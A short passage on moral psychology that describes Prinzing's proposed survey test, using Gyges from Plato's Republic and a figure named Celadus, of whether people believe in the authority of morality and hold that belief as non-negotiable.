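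Prinzing suggests a more direct test. Researchers could describe Celadus and Gyges, the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* whose ring makes him invisible and lets him get away with any crime. They could ask what each man has reason to do. If most people said that Gyges has a reason not to kill, even when killing would get him everything he wants, that would be evidence that they believe in the authority of morality. To find out whether the belief is non-negotiable, the researchers would also need to ask whether it would still be wrong for Gyges to kill if he turned out to have no such reason.
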